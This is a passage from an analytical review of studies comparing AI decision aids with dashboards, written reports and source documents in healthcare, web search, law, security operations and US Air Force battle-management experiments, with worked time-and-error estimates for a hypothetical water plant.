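Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, had people with healthcare backgrounds use a chatbot and a dashboard to examine the same heart disease model. Both offered the same methods for explaining the model's predictions. The researchers kept results from only five of the ten participants and didn't report how long people took. The study is too small to show which format is better, but it does show how each can mislead.

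Five people had to name the factor that contributed most to the prediction for a particular patient. With the chatbot, four correctly named the patient's resting blood pressure. When they used the dashboard for a different patient, all five wrongly named the factor that mattered most across all patients. The dashboard showed the results for all patients and for the individual in neighbouring panels, and people read the wrong one. The chatbot confused one person in a different way: when asked what kind of model had made the predictions, they described the language model that ran the chatbot.

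In this design, the language model chose which calculation to run but never received the result. Separate software displayed the result with a fixed template, so the model couldn't misreport it. The same method would suit the pump alert, since the technician could see the temperature reading exactly as the sensor recorded it. It wouldn't prevent the model from choosing the wrong sensor.

All three participants Barbu and colleagues interviewed wanted a tool that combined the two formats. *Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026) tested one way of doing this, an assistant that changes the live screen of the program a person is using. People with this assistant averaged 182 seconds per task with 100% accuracy, compared with 242 seconds and 91.7% for people with an ordinary chat assistant. An AI agent that did the tasks by itself was faster than both but only 79.2% accurate. Nobody used the programs without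 an assistant, so the result supports placing AI help inside an existing display but doesn't show that it is better than the display alone.

### How much depends on the dashboard

An AI tool may work better than one dashboard but worse than another. Experiments in intensive care show that one display can work much better than another even when neither gives advice.

In one study, 20 critical care doctors reviewed the records of patients who were said to be bleeding and answered questions about them. Each doctor used the standard electronic record for four patients and a redesigned display for another four. The redesigned display put the most valuable data first and grouped it by body system. The figures below are medians.

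| | Redesigned display | Standard record |
|---|---|---|
| Data points per patient | 102 | 1,008 |
| Time for the first patient | 93 seconds | 145 seconds |
| Time for the fourth patient | 54 seconds | 112 seconds |
| Errors per doctor | 0.5 | 2 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 38.8 | 58 |

Doctors became faster with both displays, but by the fourth patient they still needed less than half as long with the redesigned display as with the standard record. If an AI summary had let them answer in 80 seconds, a vendor could truthfully have advertised a 29% reduction in time compared with the standard record, even though the doctors would have taken 48% longer than with the redesigned display.

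In a similar test, twelve experienced nurses in a burn and trauma unit in Salt Lake City used paper mock-ups of an integrated display and of their usual displays. The integrated display combined information about medication, patients and team communication that they normally had to collect from several places. They answered 85.3% of questions correctly with it and 61.8% with the usual displays, and their median time fell from 42.1 to 26.0 seconds. When other clinicians used a new display to assess a whole intensive care unit, they also saved time and reported less workload, but the difference in errors was not significant.

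The redesigned display for doctors left out about nine-tenths of the data in the standard record. That probably explains much of its speed, but it creates the same risk of omission as an AI alert. If a patient's problem had appeared only in the 900 omitted data points, the doctor would have had to look elsewhere. However, the display's designers chose the data in advance, so a hospital can examine that choice once, while an AI system may select different data for every case.

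The effect of a dashboard also varies between users. *VERA* (2026) describes a dashboard for assessing LLM systems in light of the European Union's AI Act, and reports a small test comparing the dashboard with the raw files it summarises. Ten people took a median of 30 seconds per question with the dashboard and 56 seconds with the files, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. The two people who were best at reading the raw files stayed just as accurate and roughly halved their time. People who had got everything wrong with the files tended to become more accurate instead, and one of them also became 20 seconds slower. A test of a display might therefore show time savings if all the operators are experts, but fewer mistakes if they are beginners.

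### Adding a recommendation to a display of the patient

Most operators who receive AI advice will still have a dashboard, so a more practical question is what the advice adds. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* tested this with 35 surgeons, physicians and other trauma-trained staff from six American hospital systems. In 12 simulated cases adapted from the records of injured children, they decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or a neurosurgical operation. For each case, they heard a spoken report of about 90 seconds and then had 30 more seconds to finish answering.

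Every case included a monitor showing the child's vital signs. Three cases offered no other help. In another three, a simulated AI system also displayed the important findings as the speaker reported them, marked the abnormal ones and used colour to show changes in vital signs. In the remaining six, the same display added estimated risks and a recommendation about each treatment when the report ended. A quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

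The display without a recommendation, which the researchers call information synthesis, works much like a dashboard. It updates continuously, shows abnormalities and trends, and leaves the decision to the doctor. The main difference is that AI would have to pick out the findings from the examination. Comparing the two AI versions therefore comes closest to testing a dashboard with an AI recommendation against one without.

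The odds ratios below compare the odds of a correct decision. For example, if people were right 56% of the time without AI, an odds ratio of 1.80 would correspond to being right about 70% of the time with it.

| Comparison | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis against no AI | 1.26 (0.79–1.98) | No |
| Synthesis and recommendation against no AI | 1.80 (1.21–2.70) | Yes |
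| Synthesis and recommendation against synthesis alone | 1.44 (0.96–2.14) | No |

Neither AI version significantly changed how long people took to give their first or final answer. People ran out of time in only eight of 816 decisions.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the synthesis didn't help. People made 204 decisions with it and 408 with the recommendation, so the test of the synthesis was less sensitive. Its confidence interval also includes improvements larger than the one found for the recommendation. The accuracy of final answers depended partly on when people chose them:

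| | Chosen during the report | Chosen after the report |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% correct | 55% correct |
| Synthesis | 55% correct | 65% correct |
| Synthesis and recommendation | 64% correct | 68% correct |

After the report, people who had only the synthesis were nearly as accurate as those who also had a recommendation. Some participants said they used the display to review findings and check their reasoning, which might explain the improvement. But people chose when to answer, so those who waited may have differed from those who didn't, or may have had easier cases.

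It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the recommendations. The published counts imply that in 328 of the 408 decisions, about 80%, people chose their final answer before the recommendation appeared. In 134 of these, they had moved on to the next case and never saw it. Only 16 answers changed from wrong to right after a recommendation appeared.

The two AI displays were identical until the report ended, but the answers people chose during the report were 64% correct in one condition and 55% correct in the other. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers grouped the answers, because a wrong answer that someone later corrected was not counted as chosen during the report. Sixteen corrections are too few to explain the whole gap, so chance may also have contributed to the recommendation's apparent success.

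Participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between right and wrong recommendations, which also suggests that people seldom just followed them. The researchers think conflicting advice made people reconsider. One emergency physician said that even a wrong recommendation was useful because "it forces me to stop and think". Twelve participants ignored the recommendations, and several of them thought the advice lacked nuance.

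### When the prediction contradicts the dashboard

*How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State University, 2025) reports that an AI prediction had much more influence, and did more damage when it was wrong. In the experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses monitored ten patients remotely and rated, from 0 to 10, how concerned they were that each would soon need emergency care.

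In every case, people saw a display of the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. Some cases had only this display, while in others the AI added a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, annotations on the relevant data, or both. The annotations are similar to attached evidence because they direct people to particular readings.

Accurate predictions improved people's performance by 50% to 60%. When the prediction was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%. The researchers counted higher concern for emergencies and lower concern for other patients as better performance, so a fall this large could mean that people worried more about the stable patients than about those in danger.

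The annotations had very little effect, even when the data they marked didn't support the AI's prediction. Mike Rayo, one of the researchers, said the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". People followed it even though the evidence against it was on the same screen, so having evidence close at hand evidently doesn't guarantee that people will give it enough weight.

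The red bar could still be worth adding. If a right prediction improves performance by 55% and a wrong one reduces it by 100%, the gains and losses balance when about 35% of predictions are wrong, so a system with a lower error rate would improve average performance. This estimate is rough because it treats every wrong prediction as among the worst and gives no extra weight to missed emergencies. A hospital that cares more about its worst cases than its average might reject a system that improves the average.

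The trauma staff were much less affected by wrong advice. They had more training than most of the nursing participants, and they usually saw the recommendation only after forming their own view. Either difference could explain the result. If the deadline allowed, a designer at the water plant could give operators time to form their own view by showing the curves as soon as the alarm sounds and adding the AI's diagnosis a few seconds later.

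### Surveys and a missing experiment

Surveys of people who already use AI dashboards are more favourable. Sultana surveyed 168 users in six settings, including factories, hospitals and utilities. Where dashboards had more AI features, people made decisions faster and with more confidence. The survey covers real workplaces, which most of the experiments don't, but it can't show that the AI caused the difference.

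Organisations that buy AI features may already have better data, newer equipment and more experienced staff. Suppose technicians take 40 seconds to respond to an alarm at a modern plant and 70 at an older one, mainly because the older plant has unreliable sensors. If only the modern plant has AI, a survey will associate AI with responses that are 30 seconds faster, even if removing the AI would change nothing. Researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured, which in Sultana's case included data quality, training and organisation size.

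A survey conducted at one time also can't show whether new tools made teams faster or whether fast, well-run teams received the tools first. The score for AI features combined forecasts, fault detection, recommendations, chat and explanations, so a high score doesn't show which feature helped.

None of the experiments described here added source links to an otherwise identical AI output and compared both versions with a dashboard.

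The result of such an experiment at the water plant would probably depend on what the links added. Links to the vibration and temperature records lead to curves that a good dashboard already shows, so they might save a technician only the few seconds it takes to find those curves. They could save much more time if the dashboard is cluttered. The March maintenance entry isn't on the dashboard, and a technician without the link might never think to look for it.

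## AI outputs compared with static reports and source documents

"Documents" can mean raw records that the operator has to search or a finished report that somebody wrote for the decision, and an AI output can save much more time in the first case. The March maintenance entry sits in a log with hundreds of others, so a technician would need far longer to find it there than to open a link in the AI alert. If the evening supervisor had mentioned the entry in the shift report, the link would save almost no time.

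Suppose the technician needs 6 minutes to find the entry in the log, 50 seconds to read the alert and check its link, and 30 seconds to read the shift report. The alert saves more than five minutes compared with the log, but takes 20 seconds longer than a report that mentions the entry. If the report doesn't mention it, the technician still has to search the log. Let s be the share of alarms for which the report contains what the technician needs. The average time with the report is then

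30 + 360 × (1 − s) seconds.

This equals the alert's 50 seconds when s is about 94%. Assuming the AI always finds the right entry, the report is therefore faster only if its writer nearly always anticipates the question.

### Asking an AI instead of searching the web

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) compared AI answers with ordinary web search. In spring 2023, 90 American crowdworkers imagined running a delivery service and made five choices between two vehicles. The better vehicle had more cargo space for its length. One group used a search engine that returned links to web pages, and the other used a tool based on GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences and showed no sources.

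The fifth choice included a Toyota whose cargo space the AI tended to get wrong because it confused the figures for raised and folded seats.

| | Search engine | AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct, four routine choices | 92% | 95% |
| Correct, misleading choice | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience (1 to 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

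On the misleading choice, the tool gave 27 of the 51 AI users a wrong answer, and all 27 chose the wrong vehicle. They had no sources to open. They could have asked again, but none of them rephrased the question or looked up a measurement afterwards. AI users rated their results as no less reliable than search users rated theirs.

Based on these averages, AI users would make more correct choices overall if fewer than about 6% of choices were misleading. That threshold may be too high, because their three-point lead on routine choices could be due to chance.

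In a second experiment, with 120 people and the older GPT-3, Spatharioti and colleagues coloured the numbers in the AI's answers according to the model's confidence. On the misleading choice, 26% of people answered correctly without colours, 53% when the tool marked doubtful numbers in red, and 58% when it also marked the others in green. The colours mainly prompted people to ask again. But the researchers had arranged for the model to have low confidence in its wrong answer. If the model had mixed up the two seat positions with high confidence, the tool would have marked the wrong number green.

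A larger test was more favourable to AI. *How Generative AI is Transforming Consumer Decision-making*, from the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions, describes an experiment in which 1,503 Americans used either ChatGPT or Google to choose a smartphone or a theme park. ChatGPT users were faster and more accurate. In the harder task, choosing a theme park, 59% of them chose correctly, compared with 39% of Google users. Only 12% of ChatGPT users visited another website, compared with 73% of Google users, so their accuracy depended almost entirely on ChatGPT being right.

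### Patient records with and without a cited summary

Hospital staff often have to search hundreds of notes about one patient. Two trials tested whether AI summaries with references to those notes would help.

*A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (Gao, Balu and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool at Duke University's health system that searches a patient's record and attaches a citation to every claim. For claims from notes, it also shows the relevant passage. Twenty doctors, nurses and other staff each completed ten cases, five with Scout and five with the record alone. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025), eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight heart failure patients. For half the patients, they had both the record and an AI summary with references at the bottom.

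| | Scout | Heart failure summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Time with the record alone | 9.67 minutes | 10.30 minutes |
| Time with AI | 6.03 minutes | 9.45 minutes |
| Is the time difference significant? | Yes | No |
| Quality | Accuracy 0.20 points higher out of 10 with AI (not significant) | 86.7% correct with AI, 88.1% without |

Scout probably saved more time than the heart failure summary because it did more of the task. Staff had to fill in a form, for example for a meeting about a cancer patient, and Scout could produce text in the format they asked for. Part of the time saved was therefore writing time, not decision time. The heart failure summary was a fixed document, in effect a static report written by an AI, and physicians still had to answer every question themselves.

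The heart failure trial was also too small to rule out a useful time saving. With about 30 reviews in each condition, the margin of error on the time difference is roughly two minutes. Practice affected review time more than the summaries did. Physicians took 12.5 minutes for their first patient and 8.6 for their last. Those who relied more on the summary finished faster, but physicians who were in a hurry may have relied on it more. Seven of the eight physicians said the summaries would save them time.

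Duke's staff rated their own performance slightly worse with Scout, although senior physicians who didn't know which tool the staff had used scored the work at least as highly. Gao and colleagues suggest that people become more familiar with information, and so more confident, when they find it themselves. In the vehicle experiment, by contrast, people rated wrong AI answers as reliable.

Reviewers also checked all 187 claims in five of Scout's outputs and found six without proper support, two of which were true but lacked a citation. This rate of about 3% is much lower than in most audits of AI web search, but it still amounts to more than one such claim per patient. The five outputs were probably worse than average, because they contained a third of all the claims that an automatic checker had flagged across 70 outputs.

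Neither trial tested the same AI summary without references, so the results don't show what the references contributed. The trials also included no planted errors, so they can't show whether staff would have caught a serious one.

Pharmacists saved even more time when software looked up the information for them. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, they took an average of 2.33 minutes per prescription alone and 1.12 minutes with AI. The system retrieved the relevant parts of each medicine's package insert, but it also picked out the prescriptions most likely to have problems, so the retrieved text was only part of the help. With the more interactive tool in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), clinicians took about as long as they did without it. Their accuracy was 10 percentage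 points higher with the tool, but that comparison had only eight participants, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Physicians' usual references

A doctor who is unsure about a diagnosis can consult a reference work, which is a static document but is not about the particular patient. In a 2024 trial, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians either GPT-4 and their usual references or the references alone. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports median diagnostic scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the average time per case as 519 seconds with GPT-4 and 565 without. Neither difference was statistically significant.

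GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases. The physicians may have asked it the wrong questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impressions, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial tested neither explanation.

Later trials found larger gains in quality, but not in speed. In one, 92 physicians decided how to manage five patients' care. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed three cases each. Those with ChatGPT-4o and the usual references got 77.5% right, while those with only the references got 32.4%. A good answer from an AI can help students more than specialists because students know less about rheumatology.

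These trials used general chatbots, not tools designed around citations. OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, does cite its sources. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) found no confirmed fabrications among 4,979 of its citations, but they didn't test whether the citations supported the answers. A registered trial, Veeva's *Physician Response Evaluation with Contextual Insights vs Standard Engines*, will compare OpenEvidence with ChatGPT in about 56 physicians. It has no group using ordinary references, so it can't show whether a cited AI answer is better than looking something up.

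Researchers also disagree about how to judge such a tool. The medical publisher JMIR quotes one researcher, Ghassemi, who sees insufficient evidence that any of these systems will improve patients' outcomes. Another, Rodman, replies in effect that nobody expects a reference work to do that. If these tools are judged as reference works, a fair trial would measure how quickly physicians find the right information and how often they act on it correctly.

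### Intelligence, security and legal analysts

*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of AI for investigations based on public information, found no paper that tested whether AI help made decisions faster, more accurate or better calibrated. This gap exists even though analysts, who draw conclusions from documents, seem natural users of linked AI summaries. *Communicating Intel to Decision-Makers* (2023) surveyed 22 decision-makers about how they use written reports, but a questionnaire can't show how well they decide.

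Research on security analysts provides somewhat closer evidence. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) summarises a 2023 trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot with 149 novice analysts. The assistant made them about 26% faster and 7% more accurate, and it saved the most time on summarising incidents. However, Microsoft was testing its own product, and the trial was not blinded and did not compare the assistant with a finished report by another analyst.

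Lawyers also work from source documents. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reported that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently. A later trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, added a tool that retrieves legal sources. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan law school's magazine, 127 students each did two tasks with this tool, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two without AI. Both AI tools significantly improved quality.

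A summary by the website Best of AI reports productivity gains of 38% to 115% with the source-based tool and 34% to 140% with o1-preview. These ranges overlap almost completely, so they don't indicate that retrieving sources made students faster than an AI that reasoned at length. But the tools also differed in other ways, and the students were producing documents rather than deciding how to act on them.

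*Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) found that financial analysts' forecasts became less accurate when they used AI to prepare reports. The researchers examined whether the AI had supplied weaker evidence, whether the text was repetitive and whether analysts had put speed ahead of review. The study used published reports instead of randomly assigning analysts to use AI, so it is weaker evidence that AI caused the decline than a randomized trial would be. But it measured whether the conclusions were right, which most studies of AI-assisted reports don't do.

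### When somebody has already written the report

An AI summary helps a reader who already has a colleague's good summary only if it is better. In medicine, AI and clinician summaries are often about equally good. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* reports average ratings of 7.00 out of 10 for GPT-4's summaries of simulated patient records and 7.39 for clinicians' summaries. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) had emergency physicians compare one-sentence AI and physician summaries of 99 visits. The study's preprint, *Physician- versus Large Language Model-Generated Clinical Summaries in the Emergency Department*, reports that they preferred the AI's summary in 50.5% of cases and the physician's in 38.4%.

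Reviewers can trust AI summaries less than physicians' summaries even when overall quality is the same. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital. Total scores were the same, but both reviewers, who didn't know who had written each summary, trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the AI's in 85.3%. The AI's versions were less complete, which may explain the difference.

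With documents this similar, any time saved is more likely to be the writer's than the reader's, and even the writer may save little after checking the AI's draft. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a study of 17 eye doctors in Kyoto, those who edited AI drafts finished discharge summaries about a minute sooner than those who wrote from scratch, but the difference could be due to chance, and their referrals took longer. The three physicians in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) rated AI drafts as comparable to their own work but saved no review time, because they were responsible for the report and still had to verify all of it.

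None of these studies gave one group a colleague's finished report and another group an AI output with the same facts and linked evidence, then timed and scored both groups' decisions.

#### Static and interactive versions

Some experiments have tested whether people do better with interactive visuals than with static ones. In *Patient-centered visualization of multistage cancer treatment trajectories* (2026), people answered questions about a timeline of cancer treatment. With a redesigned static version, 87% of answers were correct and each question took an average of 25.7 seconds. With the interactive version, 81% were correct, the average was 32.0 seconds, and people were less confident. *Does Interaction Improve Bayesian Reasoning with Visualization?* (2021) found no significant difference in accuracy between interactive and static charts among 472 people working out a probability.

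By contrast, *ReLay* (2026) found higher comprehension with the AI output. Fifty people read one summary of medical research written by an expert and another that an AI had adapted to their questions. They scored 9.03 on comprehension with the expert's summary and 9.83 with the AI's. The summaries also differed in length and style, so adapting the AI's summary to their questions may not have caused the improvement.

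These results are compatible if interaction helps mainly when the writer can't predict what the reader will need. A static timeline can display the important dates prominently, while users of an interactive one have to find them. The ability to ask questions is more useful when the answer isn't on the page.

### What a fixed report keeps and loses

A supervisor can check a shift report once for everyone who reads it. If six people each get a separate AI answer instead, there are six answers to check. If each check takes 5 minutes, that is 30 minutes in total instead of 5, and some people will probably skip the check.

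A report also gives the whole team the same facts. Spatharioti and colleagues set their AI tool to give identical answers to identical questions, but on the misleading choice 27 people still got a wrong answer and 24 a right one. Among people who asked only once, most who got the wrong answer had pasted in the original question, while those who got the right one had usually reworded it. Two technicians could similarly get different figures for the same pump, each assuming the other had seen the same figure.

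The disadvantage of a common version is that everyone shares its mistakes. If a report has a 5% chance of giving a wrong figure, all three people on a shift have a 5% chance of being wrong together. If each of them instead gets an AI answer with an independent 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one is wrong rises to 14%, but the chance that all three are wrong falls to 1 in 8,000. This helps only if they compare answers. In practice, AI errors are rarely independent, because colleagues use the same model and records.

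Written reports can also supply context that a brief alert leaves out. Security analysts interviewed for *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) wanted reports to include the assumptions behind them and connect the evidence to the conclusion clearly enough for someone else to check the reasoning. Clinicians in *Development of a digital tool to support overview in complex patient cases* responded better to summaries that people had prepared than to passages copied from the notes. An AI output could include the same context, but each addition would increase reading time.

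The main weakness of a report is that it goes out of date. The 22:00 shift report doesn't show that the bearing has warmed since midnight, and the technician can't get an explanation from it, though the supervisor may still be reachable by phone. An AI with access to newer records may still fail to use them. One of the main errors that reviewers found in Scout's outputs was citing an old finding that more recent documents contradicted. A plant could keep the supervisor's report and have the AI add only what has changed since 22:00, with links, which would leave much less new text to check.

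### What a short summary leaves out

Critics of short evidence argue that it omits things a full document would reveal. Physicians who have used AI summaries often report this problem. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, analysed ten physicians' comments on 147 summaries. The physicians noted missing information 46 times and invented or wrong information five times. One summary left out that a patient was having tests for a kidney transplant, although this was in a note the AI had summarised.

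The software used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023 that could process only a few pages at a time, so current systems should omit less. But other tools also produce incomplete summaries. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, clinicians judged 45% of AI summaries not thorough enough. Physicians may also report fewer omissions than there are because, as Kahl and colleagues point out, missing information is harder to detect than a false statement.

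Even when a document is complete, readers can miss what is in it. *OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)* found that people who extracted data from eye patients' records by hand took 25.2 minutes per record and were 82% accurate. With AI help, accuracy was 97%. The AI often found complications after surgery that human reviewers had overlooked, particularly in patients with many visits. The work of Duke's staff also scored 0.84 points out of 10 higher for completeness with Scout than with the record alone.

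People also leave things out when they write summaries. In the comparison using simulated records, GPT-4 was less likely than clinicians to omit important information from its summaries. Clinicians took a median of 7 minutes and 8 seconds to read a record, which is most of a ten-minute British appointment, and a doctor with less time can't benefit from everything in the full record. In the experiment with science articles, people shown three passages judged answers about as accurately overall as people given the full article.

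The objection is still a good reason to keep the full document available. A technician who reads a summary doesn't know what the AI left out, whereas one who stops halfway through the log at least knows that the rest is unread. The AI can also repeat an omission. If it always leaves out entries about suction pressure, every technician who relies on it will miss them, while technicians who search the log themselves will probably each miss different entries.

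*CARE* (2026) tested a system that flags important sentences missing from a medical summary. Three clinicians took about 11 minutes per review with or without it, even though it added an average of 25 flags to each review. But the researchers counted an omission as found whenever the system flagged it, and they didn't record whether clinicians accepted or rejected the flags. The clinicians may have spent no extra time because they ignored many of the flags.

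## Faster outputs and faster decisions in operational trials

However quickly software flags 25 possible omissions in a medical summary, a clinician still has to read the flags. Companies and officials usually advertise the speed of the software. Operators need to know the total time to a decision, which also includes the time to read the output, check it and choose, plus the expected time to repair mistakes:

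total time = produce + read + check + choose + (m × R)

Here m is the chance that the choice is wrong, and R is the time it takes to fix the mistake. Laboratory experiments on attached evidence usually time only reading, checking and choosing.

Suppose the water plant's AI system takes 5 seconds to write an alert. The technician needs 15 seconds to read it and decide, and another 40 seconds to check the linked records. As before, 10% of alerts are wrong, a check catches 80% of those, and acting on a wrong alert wastes 1,800 seconds.

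| | Checks the records | Skips the check |
|---|---|---|
| Produce the alert | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Read and choose | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Check | 40 seconds | 0 |
| Expected repair | 36 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Total | 96 seconds | 200 seconds |

A manager who stopped timing when the technician made a choice would record 60 seconds with the check and 20 without it, and might conclude that checking wastes time. Software that wrote the alert instantly would save only 5 seconds, with or without the check.

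### The US Air Force's planning experiments

The best-known speed figures come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), which are experiments with battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during combat. In DASH 2, in July 2025, six companies and a team of military programmers had two weeks to build tools that recommend a weapon system for a given target. According to Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as people working alone and were about as accurate.

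Other accounts of DASH 2 give different figures. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, says the tools made recommendations 16 times faster. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude says the software produced 10 options in about 8 seconds, while operators took 16 minutes to produce 3, which makes the software 120 times faster. The officials may have been describing different teams or counting different things, so none of these figures reliably measures the overall gain.

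Some of the options wouldn't have worked. Claude described software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud cover. One company's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, though Ohlund said a single correction would have raised this above 90%. The War Zone called such errors hallucinations in its headline, but that word usually means false content invented by an AI model. In the cloud example, the software left out a relevant factor, so links to accurate records wouldn't necessarily reveal the error.

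In DASH 3, held in September 2025, the tools had to produce complete plans, including supporting aircraft, fuel and routes. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that they did so in under a minute, and that 97% of the best system's plans were viable. American, Canadian and British operators typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. Ohlund said the team observed no hallucinations. However, the simulation didn't fully include weather, which staff added by hand as events such as airfield closures, so the result doesn't show whether the tools could avoid the kind of mistake Claude described.

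The 97% and 48% figures also compare the best of several tools with people's typical performance on an unfamiliar task. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Ohlund explains that the organisers deliberately put operators under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but people often forgot parts of it.

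The company behind the best tool had also reformatted the data and translated the written material so that its software could use them. The one-minute figure for producing a plan leaves out this preparation. A day of preparation would outweigh the time saved in a single exercise, but it would hardly matter to a headquarters that used the same data for months. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and producing these plans is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

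Neither experiment isolated the effect of attached evidence. The final demonstrations in DASH 2 compared crews with and without the tools, but the published times mainly measure how long it took to produce recommendations, not to choose between them. DefenseScoop reports that the tools often gave reasons for their rankings and that this made battle managers more confident.

### Reviewing thirty options

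If a planner spent 20 seconds reviewing each of 30 options from software as fast as DASH 3's, the review would add ten minutes, and the total time would fall from 19 minutes to 11 instead of to one. At 36 seconds per option, the software would save no time. If attached evidence halved the 20-second review, it would save five minutes, while faster software could save at most one.

Longer lists quickly become impossible to read. Two of the DASH 2 companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At 20 seconds per solution, one person would need more than 33 hours to review either tool's output.

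But planners may not need to read everything. The table combines the published shares of viable plans with invented times for review and repair. It assumes that repairing an unworkable plan takes 30 minutes and that a full review always prevents one.

| | Produce | Review | Expected repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone, 48% viable | 19 minutes | Included | 15.6 minutes | 34.6 minutes |
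| Software, 97% viable, no review | 1 minute | 0 | 0.9 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| Software, 70% viable, no review | 1 minute | 0 | 9 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Software, all 30 options reviewed | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 0 | 11 minutes |

On these assumptions, a full review wastes time with the best tool and takes about as much time as it saves with one that is right 70% of the time. A planner who needs any viable plan, not the best one, can save more time by stopping at the first option that passes. With the 70% tool, that takes 1.4 reviews on average, or about half a minute.

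This shortcut depends on the options failing for different reasons. If the software doesn't account for cloud cover, all its infrared options may fail together, and the planner could work through a long list without finding a good one. Independent evidence about the weather would then help the planner more than another hundred options.

A follow-up in May 2026 comes closest to giving a total time. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, describes how the Air Force linked tools for three stages of planning and had operators test them while developers made changes. Captain Adam Sochia, one of the battle managers, said that a week earlier the team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, but could complete five or six in that time with the tool. That is about ten minutes each, a large gain but far smaller than a factor of 120.

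The tasks were different, though, and this is one person's estimate after a week of practice. The Air Force was still analysing the data when DefenseScoop published *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the official account of a later sprint, reports that a well-designed team of people and machines can free operators' attention, but gives no decision times or error rates.

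### Maven and the Minab strike

Unlike a bad plan in an exercise, a strike on the wrong target cannot be corrected. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources and helps military staff select targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times as many as had been possible before. On that first day, an American missile hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children.

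The causes of the Minab school strike are disputed. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* relays a later Bloomberg report in which officials familiar with the Pentagon's internal review listed outdated intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as causes. They said some staff had expected Maven to identify outdated information. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

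An analyst had reportedly noted changes at the site in 2019. But according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, the warning was in a system not connected to the main targeting database, so a link from the target to its entry in that database might have led to the same outdated information. None of these accounts describes what evidence the staff saw on their screens, so we can't tell from the strike whether attached evidence helped or misled them.

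Maven's speed also doesn't show that the decisions achieved their purpose. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of the strikes with military victory (quoted in O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

### Phishing emails and security incidents

More detailed evidence comes from security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's computers for signs of attack. Much of it comes from Microsoft, which sells the tools it tested. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups. Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as possible phishing, messages designed to trick people into revealing information or opening something harmful.

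One group worked without AI and saw the emails in random order. For the second group, an AI agent put the emails it considered malicious first, but the participants didn't know that AI had sorted them. The third group saw the emails in that same order, along with the agent's verdicts and a short explanation of each. Every group could inspect the same screenshots, web addresses and attachments, so the trial tested verdicts and explanations, not access to evidence.

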